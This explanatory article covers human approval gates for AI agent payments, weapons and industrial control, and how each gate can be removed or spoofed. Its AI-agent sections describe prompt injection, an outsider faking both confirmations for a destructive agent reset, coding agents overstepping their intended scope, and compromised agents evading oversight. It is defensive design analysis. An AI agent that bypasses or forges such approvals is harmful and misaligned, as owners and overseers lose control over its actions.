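# Protecting human approval steps from removal and forgery in weapons, industrial control and AI agents

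## What an approval gate is and how it can fail

An approval gate holds back an action until a person approves it. Armed forces use approval gates for weapons, and plant operators use them for commands to machinery. Software companies now use them for AI agents, programs in which an AI model picks the steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. As early as 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder) used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access to something, which gives a person the chance to exercise judgment. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running.

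### One payment, part by part

Payment systems are built on the assumption that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation of AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025. That assumption fails when an agent shops for its owner, so some other step has to obtain the owner's approval.

The payments company Stripe does this through Link, its consumer wallet. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, from April 2026, describes a version of Link that gives an agent a one-time card backed by the owner's real card. The agent never sees the real card. Suppose the owner asks for running shoes. The agent finds a seller and creates a spend request, which Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* defines as a request to spend a specific amount at a specific seller. The owner approves the request on the web or in a phone app. Link then returns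 a credential for that one purchase, and the agent pays with it.

This small transaction has seven parts. A *rule* determines whether the owner is asked. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* offers a choice between approving each purchase and approving a budget. Under a budget, the agent handles the rest, so the shoes may arrive without another question. If the rule requires a question, a *request* appears on the owner's screen and a *person* reads it. The answer travels over a *channel*, which here is Link's website or app. Stripe says that owners of Muse, Meta's personal agent, approve the total in the chat itself.

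The system then keeps a *record* of the approval, which can range from a yes-or-no flag to a signed statement. Later steps can check only this record, not the person. The *enforcement point* is the component that blocks or releases the action. Here, it withholds the card number needed to pay until the purchase is approved. The *settings* govern all of these parts by specifying whose approval counts, which purchases need approval, which phone can be used to answer and what software does the checking.

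Of the seven parts, the request on the screen gets the most attention because it is the only one most people ever see. The enforcement point makes the arrangement a gate, because a dialog box that the agent's own program could skip would not stop the agent from acting without approval.

### Removal and spoofing

A gate can fail by removal or by spoofing. Removal means disabling, skipping or routing around the gate, so that the action runs without approval. Spoofing means making the system accept an approval that the person did not give, or gave for a different action. Both can occur at every part:

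| Part | Removal | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The rule wrongly treats the action as one that needs no approval | The rule stretches an earlier approval to cover something new |
| Request | No request appears, and the action goes ahead | The screen describes a different action from the one that is waiting |
| Person | Nobody is there to answer, and the system proceeds after a delay | Somebody else answers in the person's place |
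| Channel | A broken connection counts as a yes | Other software sends the answer |
| Record | A missing record counts as permission | Someone writes in a false approval or reuses an old one |
| Enforcement point | The action takes another route, or the check no longer runs | An approval for one action releases another |
| Settings | Someone switches the question off | Someone registers their own device as the approver's |

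In several entries in the removal column, the system treats a lack of response as approval. The fix is a fail-safe default, Saltzer and Schroeder's term for blocking an action unless a positive approval is present.

Removing an approval step tends to leave an action with no recorded approval, which an auditor can search for. If someone changed the settings, though, the log will show that no approval was necessary. After a successful spoof, the log looks normal. *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study from 2026 in which researchers probed agents for weaknesses, describes a clear case, which Kodathala and colleagues retell. An agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked, but both confirmations came from the outsider who had requested the reset, and the channel carried no proof of who was speaking. The study's conclusion points to cryptographic proof of identity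 as the remedy.

### Where the failures come from

Concern about insiders goes back at least half a century. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, observed that security at the time surrounded a computer and its users with a barrier, which does nothing to stop a malicious user who already has legitimate access. Anderson warned that such a user could modify the operating system to skip its own security controls. At an approval gate, the insider may be the approver or the administrator who manages the gate's settings. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, warn that people in oversight roles may be bribed or coerced, or may have taken the job in order to undermine oversight.

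A software fault can make an approval gate fail without anyone intending it. Such faults are hard to spot because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, ordinary use does not exercise the improper path, so nothing looks wrong until someone takes it. Whether a mistake is noticed also depends largely on how the designer phrased the rule. A mistake in a list of what is permitted tends to cause a refusal, which people complain about, while a mistake in a list of what is forbidden tends to let something through unnoticed. The payment rule "ask unless the seller is on this list" therefore fails more safely than "ask only if the seller looks suspicious".

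The agent is a newer source of failure, and a difficult one because it often helps to run the gate. It may write the request, and the program around it may show the approval prompt and collect the answer. Weng (2026) writes in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that a hardware wallet for digital money can use a trusted chip to show the transaction, but in an agent the component that writes the summary is the one under attack. An agent can go wrong through prompt injection, in which it follows instructions planted in material it reads. A poisoned tool or a tampered model can have the same effect.

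An agent may also overstep without an attacker's involvement. Weng cites benchmark research on coding agents that go beyond the scope their users intended while doing harmless tasks. Stating the authorized scope in the prompt changed the agents' behavior, but a prompt can't enforce that scope. Ditz and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently powerful agent might try to evade oversight after an attacker has compromised it.

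The designer of a gate can mostly ignore whether an agent was deceived or overreached, though the difference matters a good deal to the people who train the agent. Kodathala and colleagues assume a fully adversarial agent, one that chooses every tool call and every word of explanation. A gate that holds against such an agent should also hold against a confused one.

### Five requirements

A gate that resists both removal and spoofing has to meet five requirements:

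1. Every route to the action passes the gate.
2. The agent cannot supply the answer.
3. The person sees the real action.
4. The approval fits only that action.
5. Nobody can change the settings unnoticed.

None of these demands began with AI. The demand that every route pass through the gate comes from Anderson's *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to always run, and to be small enough to test completely. He then assessed a Honeywell computer of the time against these conditions. Its hardware confined each program to its own stretch of memory, but the confinement lapsed whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the check did not always run. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor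 either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. To fix this, Anderson proposed gathering the security functions into a small kernel.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the broader principle *complete mediation*, which means that the system checks authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Link's design goes a long way towards this by keeping the real card from the agent. But if the same agent also controls a browser in which the owner has saved a card number, it has a second way to spend the owner's money that doesn't pass through Link's gate.

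To keep the agent from supplying the answer, a system needs a *trusted path*, a channel between person and system that other software can neither imitate nor answer. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in its glossary that only the user or the system's security functions can activate it. A typed "yes" in a chat falls far short of this because the agent writes in the same chat. An approval inside a chat window could still qualify if a separate component drew the button and received the tap, and if nothing the agent wrote could pass for that button. In AP2, the shopping agent obtains the owner's signed mandates through a separate "Trusted Surface". AP2 also requires validation to happen in deterministic code, which gives the same result every time and doesn't rely on a model's judgment.

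For the person to see the real action, something other than the agent has to compose the request from the action itself. This is called trusted rendering. It comes from research on electronic documents, where "what you see is what you sign" means that the text on the screen must match the data the signature covers. Weng applies this rule to agents and calls it Consent Integrity. A trusted component shows the action's security-relevant facts, the agent cannot draw over the display or answer it, and the person's consent applies only to the action shown.

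The last condition, binding, requires that an approval fit only one action. Link's one-time credential is a modest example, because it works for a single purchase. A budget binds much more loosely, because the owner who grants one is approving purchases nobody has described yet.

Anyone who can change an approval gate's settings may be able to bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this problem with a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can read a file, one must check the file's access list, then whether he may change that list, then whether he may change who may change it, and so on. Similarly, a person who cannot approve a payment but can edit the list of approvers can in effect approve it. Settings sometimes have to change, such as when staff leave or phones break, so every change should be visible to someone other than the person making it. A log ensures this only if the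 person making the change cannot alter the log. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of relying on records of tampering, since a clever attacker can undo them.

The two 2026 papers explain in detail how to bind an approval and how to show the real action, but they largely assume that every route passes through the gate and that the gate's settings are safe. Kodathala and colleagues trust the machine that hosts the gate, including its policy, and Weng's prototype assumes that the agent cannot take a consequential action without going through the gate. These assumptions are a reasonable way to limit a paper's scope, but a real installation has to make them true, because an agent that can bypass the gate doesn't need to forge an approval.

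### Digests and signatures

Binding depends on identifying an action exactly, which a digest does. A digest function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a string of 256 bits. If one character of the data changes, so does the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. The system must first write the action in a fixed form, because the same payment would produce a different digest if its amount and seller were listed in a different order.

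A digest doesn't show who approved the action, so the gate also needs a digital signature. The approver's device keeps a private key secret and uses it to compute a signature over the digest. The gate holds the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

Let *a* be the action the person approved, *b* the action about to run, and H the digest function. The enforcement point releases *b* only if the signature on H(*a*) is valid under the person's public key and H(*b*) = H(*a*). If the price has changed from $40 to $400 since the approval, the digests differ and *b* does not run. But a copy of last week's approval for an identical purchase would pass both tests. Designers therefore include a random number and an expiry time in the data the device signs, and the gate marks each approval as used.

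A valid signature proves that someone used the key, which is less than it may seem. Kodathala and colleagues point to a limit of passkeys, signing keys that a person's device uses after a touch, PIN or biometric check: the device does not display what it signs, so the person sees whatever the web page shows. Digests and signatures can make an approval hard to forge or reuse, but the request still has to come from a source the person can trust. (How the device guards its key is a further matter, for which hardware makers offer attestation, signed evidence about the device.)

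### What a sound gate leaves to the person

Even when all five requirements hold, a person can make a bad decision. The owner of the shopping agent may see the true seller and the true price, on a phone the agent cannot reach, and still approve a purchase from a shop that will never send any shoes. The gate worked correctly in this case, since nobody removed it or spoofed the approval.

Weng states that Consent Integrity guarantees a faithful presentation, but not that the person understands it. Kodathala and colleagues also exclude cases where someone knowingly approves a harmful action. They used simulated people and language models as approvers in their tests, so their results don't show how often real people catch a bad request.

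Ditz and colleagues draw on earlier research to list four things a human overseer needs: enough knowledge of the system and of what an intervention will do, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. A sound gate gives the approver the power to stop an action and part of the necessary knowledge, an accurate account of what is about to happen. It cannot prevent an approver from being tired, threatened or badly motivated, and too many approval requests can cause approval fatigue.

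## Approval in weapons: consent lines, coded locks and fire-control software

In the payment example, the approval step worked because Link kept the card number from the agent until the owner approved. Weapon designers have worked on the same problem for much longer. They have put the human consent step in very different places, from a wire that runs into the bomb to a line in an operating procedure, and its location largely determines who could remove it.

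### A separate wire for consent

Armed forces call the bombs, missiles and pods that hang from an aircraft "stores". Each new type used to come with its own wiring. MIL-STD-1760, a US military standard, specifies one electrical connection for all of them. The U.S. Air Force's *Design Principles and Practices for Implementation of MIL-STD-1760 in Aircraft and Stores* (1987), a contractor's guide for engineers, traces the standard to concerns about the spread of incompatible connections and the cost of making aircraft and stores work together.

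Most of the traffic between aircraft and store crosses a digital data bus, a shared cable that carries coded messages. The store reports its condition over the bus, and the aircraft sends target data and commands such as "launch". The connector also has a few simple wires that are either on or off. One of these is *release consent*. The store may act on a safety-critical command from the bus only while the aircraft holds this wire on. A launch therefore needs both the command and the consent, and the store's own electronics enforce this.

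This separation protects against a good many ordinary faults. A program may send a valid launch command at the wrong moment, or a message may reach the wrong store. As long as the consent wire to that store is off, the command has no effect, however well formed it is. What remains is the chance that stray voltage on the wire looks like consent. The U.S. Air Force guide accordingly includes measurements of the electrical noise that radio fields and power switching cause on the release consent line. (The same connector has a signal named "interlock", but it only shows the aircraft whether the store is plugged in.)

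The protection the consent wire provides depends on what energizes it. If the pilot's switch closes the circuit, no software fault can produce consent. But if a computer reads the switch, energizes the wire and also composes the launch command, one fault in that computer can produce both the command and the consent. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event defeats several safeguards together. The connector still has two separate paths, but both now start at the same computer. This design fails the second of the five requirements, that the agent (here the fire-control software) cannot supply the answer. Routing consent through a switch or circuit that the commanding software cannot operate fixes the problem.

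The standard doesn't settle this, because the design guide lists the stores management system, the equipment on the aircraft that controls its weapons, among the subjects the standard excludes. Each aircraft's designers therefore decide how pulling the trigger puts a voltage on the wire, and sometimes they have to work with existing equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1760 Application Guidelines* (1991) include a study of fitting the standard to the F-16, an aircraft already in service, under instructions to keep the existing stores management hardware and software as far as practicable. On an aircraft like that, the independence of the consent wire presumably depends a good deal on the earlier equipment.

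Release consent is also not tied to a particular target or command, because the wire that carries it has only two states. The wire signals that someone consents to a critical action now, and the store then acts on whatever valid critical command the bus delivers. If the display shows the pilot one target while the bus carries the coordinates of another, the wire won't reveal the mismatch.

### The locks Kennedy ordered

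A consent wire is also a safeguard only if the person in the cockpit has the right to consent. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO allies, whose pilots did not clearly have that right. Inspectors for the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found aircraft on alert in Germany and Turkey with working American nuclear weapons aboard and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only American control they could see was a young sentry with a carbine. Harold Agnew, a physicist with the inspectors, told the sentry at the German airfield to shoot the bomb after the sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without authority.

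Enforcement therefore depended on an 18-year-old, because nothing in the weapon itself would have stopped a pilot who got past him. National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM-160), which President Kennedy signed in June 1962, committed the United States to fitting coded locks to the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. These locks, called *permissive action links* (PALs), are supposed to prevent anyone without the right code from arming the weapon.

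The main worry at first was allied custody of American nuclear weapons. Rogue American officers were a secondary concern, but a permissive action link (PAL) also guards against them and against terrorists who steal a weapon. The US military resisted the locks for a long time. It was eventually persuaded because commanders could disperse locked weapons widely in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, and still control their use.

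But installation was slow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some weapons had PALs, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in the region still had no PAL and that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Installation took two more years to complete. Even in 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe relied on mechanical locks.

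Someone trying to defeat the lock on a bomb can pick it or bypass it. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, in a 1987 study of nuclear control, wrote that designers saw bypassing as the harder threat from the beginning. In 1961, scientists at Livermore, one of the US weapons laboratories, gave up on an indestructible lock and set out instead to make a weapon that becomes unusable when someone interferes with its lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. Later PALs follow two published principles. The lock sits deep in the weapon, where nobody can reach it without taking the weapon apart, and tampering or too many wrong codes disables the weapon until the factory rebuilds it.

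This is an extreme form of the fail-safe default. A payment gate can decline a suspicious purchase and let the owner try again, but a PAL of this kind makes the weapon unusable. That is a sensible trade when the alternative is a stolen bomb, but a bad one for a system that someone may need in the next minute.

It is harder to judge how well the principle holds in practice, because the designs are secret. Stein and Feaver reported that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was believed to be unable to cause a detonation without the code. Admiral Gerald Miller had made a more modest claim to Congress in 1976, describing PALs as devices to "reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation". He spoke eleven years before their book, perhaps about older models, so the two statements don't directly conflict. Neither comes with published test results.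 The United States has offered design details to other nuclear powers, which suggests that the secrecy protects mainly against people without nuclear weapons.

### What a correct code proves

A PAL checks a code, not whether the president has decided to use the weapon. Feaver distinguishes an *enabling* message, which contains the code that unlocks the weapon, from an *authorization* message, which contains the order to use it. The codes a US president carries are for authorization. They identify the president to the people who receive the order, but do not unlock bombs. Miller told Congress that the order travels with a coded authentication, which recipients check all the way down the chain of command, in some cases at the weapon.

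Anyone who obtains the unlock code can open the lock, whether or not the president has decided anything. The code must therefore be kept secret to prevent forged approvals, a protection that a signature provides in a payment system. The code also releases a weapon or group of weapons without specifying a target or mission, so the approval is not bound to a particular action.

Some bombers had a further safeguard for this reason. Crews of the B-1 on alert took off with the PALs already unlocked, but a separate coded switch kept them from releasing the weapons until an authorization code arrived. By the mid-1970s the Air Force had added such controls to bombers and land-based missiles because it had come to take the insider threat seriously. (Whether anyone chose meaningful codes for the Minuteman missiles is a separate dispute.)

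The Navy's weapons at sea had no PALs, since there was little risk of capture and no foreign custody, and a submerged submarine may be unable to receive a code. The Navy relied instead on an elaborate procedure that required several keys and the participation of most of the crew. An approval step that needs a message from outside can block a legitimate order if the message cannot get through, and for years the Navy judged that danger to be greater than the danger of misuse. The United States later added a form of use control to its missile submarines as well.

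### Strong links and weak links

Accounts of nuclear safety often mention PALs together with strong links and weak links. All of them can keep a weapon from detonating, but a PAL has to withstand a person who is trying to defeat it, while strong and weak links have to protect against fires, crashes and lightning.

A *strong link* isolates the firing system from electrical energy and lets it through only in response to a specific input that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. A *weak link* is a part that the firing system needs and that fails permanently in abnormal conditions. In a fire, the weak link should fail before the strong link does, so that the weapon can no longer fire by the time its isolation is lost.

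The physicist Sidney Drell published the arithmetic behind the American design. The requirement was a chance of less than one in a million that an accident would get through. Analyses and tests gave confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one abnormal event in a thousand. The designers therefore used two. If *A* and *B* are the failures of the two links, then

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*).

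If the links are independent, the last term is also one in a thousand, and the product is one in a million. But if whatever breaks the first link also breaks the second in one case out of ten, the product is one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times worse than the requirement, even though each link alone is as reliable as before. For this reason, one link responds to a specific input from the operator and the other to the conditions of a real flight.

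The operator's input is in a sense an approval, because it exists to show that a human intends the weapon to work. But it doesn't have to be secret, because its protection comes from how unlikely an accident is to produce the same pattern. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, treated the signal pattern as generally unclassified. A PAL code has to stop people, so it would be worthless if it were unclassified. People can confuse these two kinds of protection in any approval gate, and a confirmation step that reliably prevents slips may do nothing against forgery.

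### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

A person chooses the target for a bomb or missile carried under a wing, and the hardware requires consent before releasing the weapon. In autonomous weapons, software chooses the target, and US policy is much less specific about where consent belongs. The main policy document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

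Under the directive, a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each attack. War on the Rocks complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a requirement that US policy doesn't contain. The directive's wording is vague at least partly on purpose. Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances.

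Three of the directive's definitions differ in the human's role in approving an engagement. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon can do the same, but a person can intervene to stop it.

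A supervised weapon does not wait for approval before it fires. Its operator has a screen and a way to say no, which can look like an approval gate, but if the operator says nothing, the attack goes ahead. The approval came earlier, when someone activated the weapon. If the link to the operator then fails, a semi-autonomous weapon that still needs a target has to wait for one, while a supervised weapon may carry on. There are good reasons to accept this in some cases, such as when incoming attacks are too fast or too numerous for a person to handle one by one. The directive exempts supervised systems from its special review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against such attacks by targeting materiel, such as incoming missiles.

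The directive requires "appropriate" safety measures, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in both hardware and software. What counts as appropriate depends on the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of interference by unauthorized people. For methods, the directive refers to the department's general cybersecurity instruction and to MIL-STD-882E, its system safety standard. It doesn't prescribe a particular mechanism, so a designer could comply with a cryptographic check on every operator command or with something weaker.

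It is stricter about changes. After a weapon's first operational tests, further software changes must be tested to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". This testing should catch an update that silently removes a consent step. The military services must also monitor for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. These provisions come closest to meeting the requirement that nobody can change the settings unnoticed, though they depend on people carrying out the tests.

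The directive requires the operator's screen and controls to be readily understandable to trained operators. The interface has to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, give clear feedback on the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This guards against an operator believing the weapon is waiting for an answer when it isn't. The directive also calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. It does not require trusted rendering, so the targeting software itself may compose what the operator sees.

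This omission matters more as software takes over the earlier steps. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports, citing documents seen by Bloomberg, that the department approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. The person who gives final approval may then have a sound veto but know the target only from what the software reports.

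The most concrete rule covers ending an engagement. A weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must either break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. In effect, the approval expires once the weapon leaves those limits, and the weapon must stop by default even if nobody is in contact with it.

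The directive defines failure broadly, including jamming, spoofing, coding errors and infiltration of the supply chain. But it adds that minimizing failure does not mean "never engaging targets", so it does not require inaction in every case of doubt. Declining a payment delays the owner a little, whereas the crew protected by a defensive weapon may die if it does not fire.

### The senior review

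Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment and that anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures are in place. This is also an approval step, but it applies to a whole type of weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

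It is unclear how often the review has been carried out. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. The outlet saw two possible explanations. Either no proposal had the combination of features that triggers a review, or the department had waived the review for any that did. The second would mean that waivers had replaced the review in practice, but we can't tell from the statement alone which explanation is correct.

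### Gates that rest on configuration and doctrine

Some weapons can select and attack targets on their own, but their users don't operate them that way. The clearest reported case is the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American defense company Anduril. According to Just Security, such drones can recognize and track targets and coordinate group attacks when they run on Lattice, Anduril's AI platform. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can intervene. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described a stricter arrangement, in which the drone identifies a target and the operator then makes the final decision to attack or abort. The Altius could run the whole mission alone, but its system design and standard operating procedure reportedly make it semi-autonomous.

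This is a real gate if the drone waits for the operator's answer, but the weak point is whatever makes it wait. Until approval arrives, a release-consent system withholds an input that the store needs, and a PAL keeps the weapon locked. The published account of the Altius doesn't specify which component holds back the attack, or whether the operator's answer is authenticated. If a software setting holds it back, anyone with the authority or access to change that setting can turn the drone into an autonomous weapon without altering any parts. If only the procedure holds it back, a unit under pressure can depart from the procedure. The fifth requirement is again the one at risk, and a repair would be enforcement that the people in the field cannot switch off by themselves, or at least a change of mode that others are bound to see.

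The directive offers an administrative version of that repair. Combatant commanders need specific approval from the senior officials before they use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt categories. Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of rule a prescript, and its effectiveness depends on the chain of command.

A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Because the test depends on intention, not capability alone, a weapon with a dormant ability to select its own targets could pass as semi-autonomous if nobody intends to use that ability. The directive does require the department to document that judgment before development and again before fielding, which at least leaves a record to compare with later practice.

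Reliance on doctrine predates the current drones. The directive counts certain homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they find their target only after launch. They qualify because crews follow tactics meant to ensure that only targets the operator chose are in the seeker's view when it switches on. There is no approval gate when the missile selects a target, so the operator's choice holds only if the tactics work.

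### An approval that outlives its target

Even a firm human decision can stop matching the attack it was meant to authorize. Under the directive, an operator may approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't specify how closely a group must stay together, so it's unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

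Binding an approval to its target is harder in weapons than in payments, because nobody can compute a digest of a tank formation as they can of a payment order. The weapon's software has to determine from sensor data whether a target matches what the operator approved, so the check depends on the same software the approval was supposed to constrain. The limits on time and area help because a machine can check them without recognizing the target. They narrow the range of possible errors but cannot show that a particular tank was among those the operator approved.

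Jamming widens the gap because, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, only the inputs people made before launch still count once an enemy has jammed a drone. The essay describes an attack in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026, in which a Russian drone killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. Forensic analysis showed that it flew with no link to an operator and exploded near the civilians after failing to clear a building. According to the essay, the operators had selected a category of target but no victim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues for a treaty and concludes that legal blame becomes hard to assign. Regardless of the merits of a treaty, a drone without a link has to carry its approval with it, and that approval can be no more precise than what the operator knew at launch.

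A lost link doesn't always have this effect. Just Security reports that in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators still selected the final target groups on their screens, although the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. Because the operators chose late and the drones flew autonomously only briefly, the approval stayed much closer to the action it released.

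### The 2026 review of the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In a letter to the secretary of defense, US senator Gallego (2026) dates the memorandum to June 5, 2026, which puts the deadline for the update at September 3. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

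The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and for the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that the military depends on, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This clause would bar a supplier from silently removing a consent step or from enforcing one against the government's wishes. It does not cover changes the government makes itself.

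Gallego worried that a fast rewrite would weaken testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. He also worried that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians so that the host country would withdraw American access to its bases. He asked for answers by June 26. The analyses from that summer, including NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, describe the update as pending, so they don't show whether the department met the deadline or what a new text requires. The 2023 provisions are therefore a reliable guide to policy only up to that summer. Some of this information may stay secret, because the memorandum also orders a classified annex.

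On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill, which includes rules on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes these rules. The draft keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report on Senator Mark Kelly's contribution in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

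The draft is more specific than the directive about what an operator needs. Systems would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures and near misses. If nobody could alter them, such records would help investigators determine whether a weapon had waited for a person's approval. The draft prohibits using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it still doesn't require approval of each attack, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

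A committee draft has no legal force until both chambers pass a common text and the president signs it. The panel approved the wording on human responsibility in its June vote, but that wording may not become law.

The largest gap in the public record is whether the US military deploys fully autonomous offensive weapons. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the military does not currently authorize them, and it found no reports to the contrary. But it also found no direct statement from the Pentagon that it isn't deploying them.

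## Approval in industrial control: operator commands, interlocks and safety systems

A weapon is idle most of the time, so its designers can keep it inactive until a person consents. A refinery or a power grid runs continuously, and its controllers constantly adjust valves and motors without human approval. People approve only some commands, such as opening a circuit breaker or restarting a pump. Other equipment has to stop the process if a command turns out to be dangerous or if nobody gives a needed command in time.

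### From the screen to the machine

Engineers often sort a plant's equipment into levels using the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its US and foreign partners, gives the usual version. Level 0 consists of the sensors and the actuators that move valves and switch motors. Level 1 holds the controllers, mostly small rugged computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which read the sensors and drive the actuators. Level 2 is the operator's screen and the supervisory software behind it. The higher levels hold site-wide systems, such as the archive of past measurements, and then the company's business networks.

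When an operator clicks "open" on a valve, the supervisory software sends a message to the controller, which energizes the actuator. The controller is the enforcement point, but it receives only the message, which need not show that a person clicked anything.

An intruder who can reach a controller directly doesn't need the operator's screen. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices were open to the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with equipment not used to run the plant. These systems failed the first of the five requirements, that every route to the action passes the gate. An effective repair is to take the controllers off the internet, give them proper passwords and put them on their own network.

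Controllers also run interlocks in software, such as a rule that a pump may not start while its outlet valve is closed. These catch many operator mistakes, but they fail when the controller fails. Plants that handle dangerous materials therefore add a *safety instrumented system*. SecurityWeek describes this as a system that monitors a process and, if it becomes potentially dangerous, restores it to a safe state or shuts it down. The safety system normally has its own sensors, controller and valves, so it can shut the process down whatever the ordinary controller commands.

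Unlike an approval gate, a safety instrumented system acts without waiting for anyone. An operator who approves a bad command, or an intruder who forges one, can push the process only as far as the point where the safety system trips. People still have to approve changes to the safety system's program and temporary bypasses of its functions.

### Select before operate

Grid companies operate circuit breakers in unstaffed substations from a control room that may be far away. A command to the wrong breaker can black out a district, or put voltage on a line where people are working. DNP3 and IEC 61850, two families of protocols for such commands, both offer a two-step procedure called *select-before-operate*. In DNP3 it works like this:

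1. The control room's computer sends a SELECT message that names an output and the operation it wants. Elipse's *DNP 3.0 Master Driver* notes that this message produces no action.
2. The remote unit in the substation replies. For a relay command the reply is an echo of the request, according to a protocol table from Tatsoft (2021), so the control room's computer can compare the two.
3. The computer sends an OPERATE message with the same content, and the remote unit acts.

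The remote unit also runs a timer. Rockwell Automation's *Application Layer settings* describes one that engineers set in seconds. The unit acts only if the command in the OPERATE message matches the selected command and arrives within the time limit, counted from the selection. This resembles the digest comparison for payments, but there is no signature.

The procedure catches several kinds of error. If interference changes the address in one of the messages, the two no longer match and nothing moves. An OPERATE message that a slow network delivers late finds the selection expired. Two control rooms could also try to work the same breaker at once. IEC 61850 deals with this by reservation: WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model* explains that a selected device belongs exclusively to the client that selected it until the timer runs out or the command ends. (A client here is a computer or program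 that sends commands.)

A plain IEC 61850 selection identifies only the device. NettedAutomation's *IEC 61850 Control Model* (2013) describes a variant, SelectWithValue, that also carries the intended value, such as "open". The device can then check that value before anything moves, which provides a modest form of binding between the selection and the command.

Separate select and operate steps can also help operators catch their own mistakes, if the screen keeps the steps apart. An engineer who has selected the wrong breaker can see it highlighted and cancel. But the protocol doesn't require a person to act between the two messages, and supervisory software may send both after a single click. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) also describes a supervisory product that stops polling a remote unit while a selection is pending, so an operator who pauses for long may see out-of-date readings.

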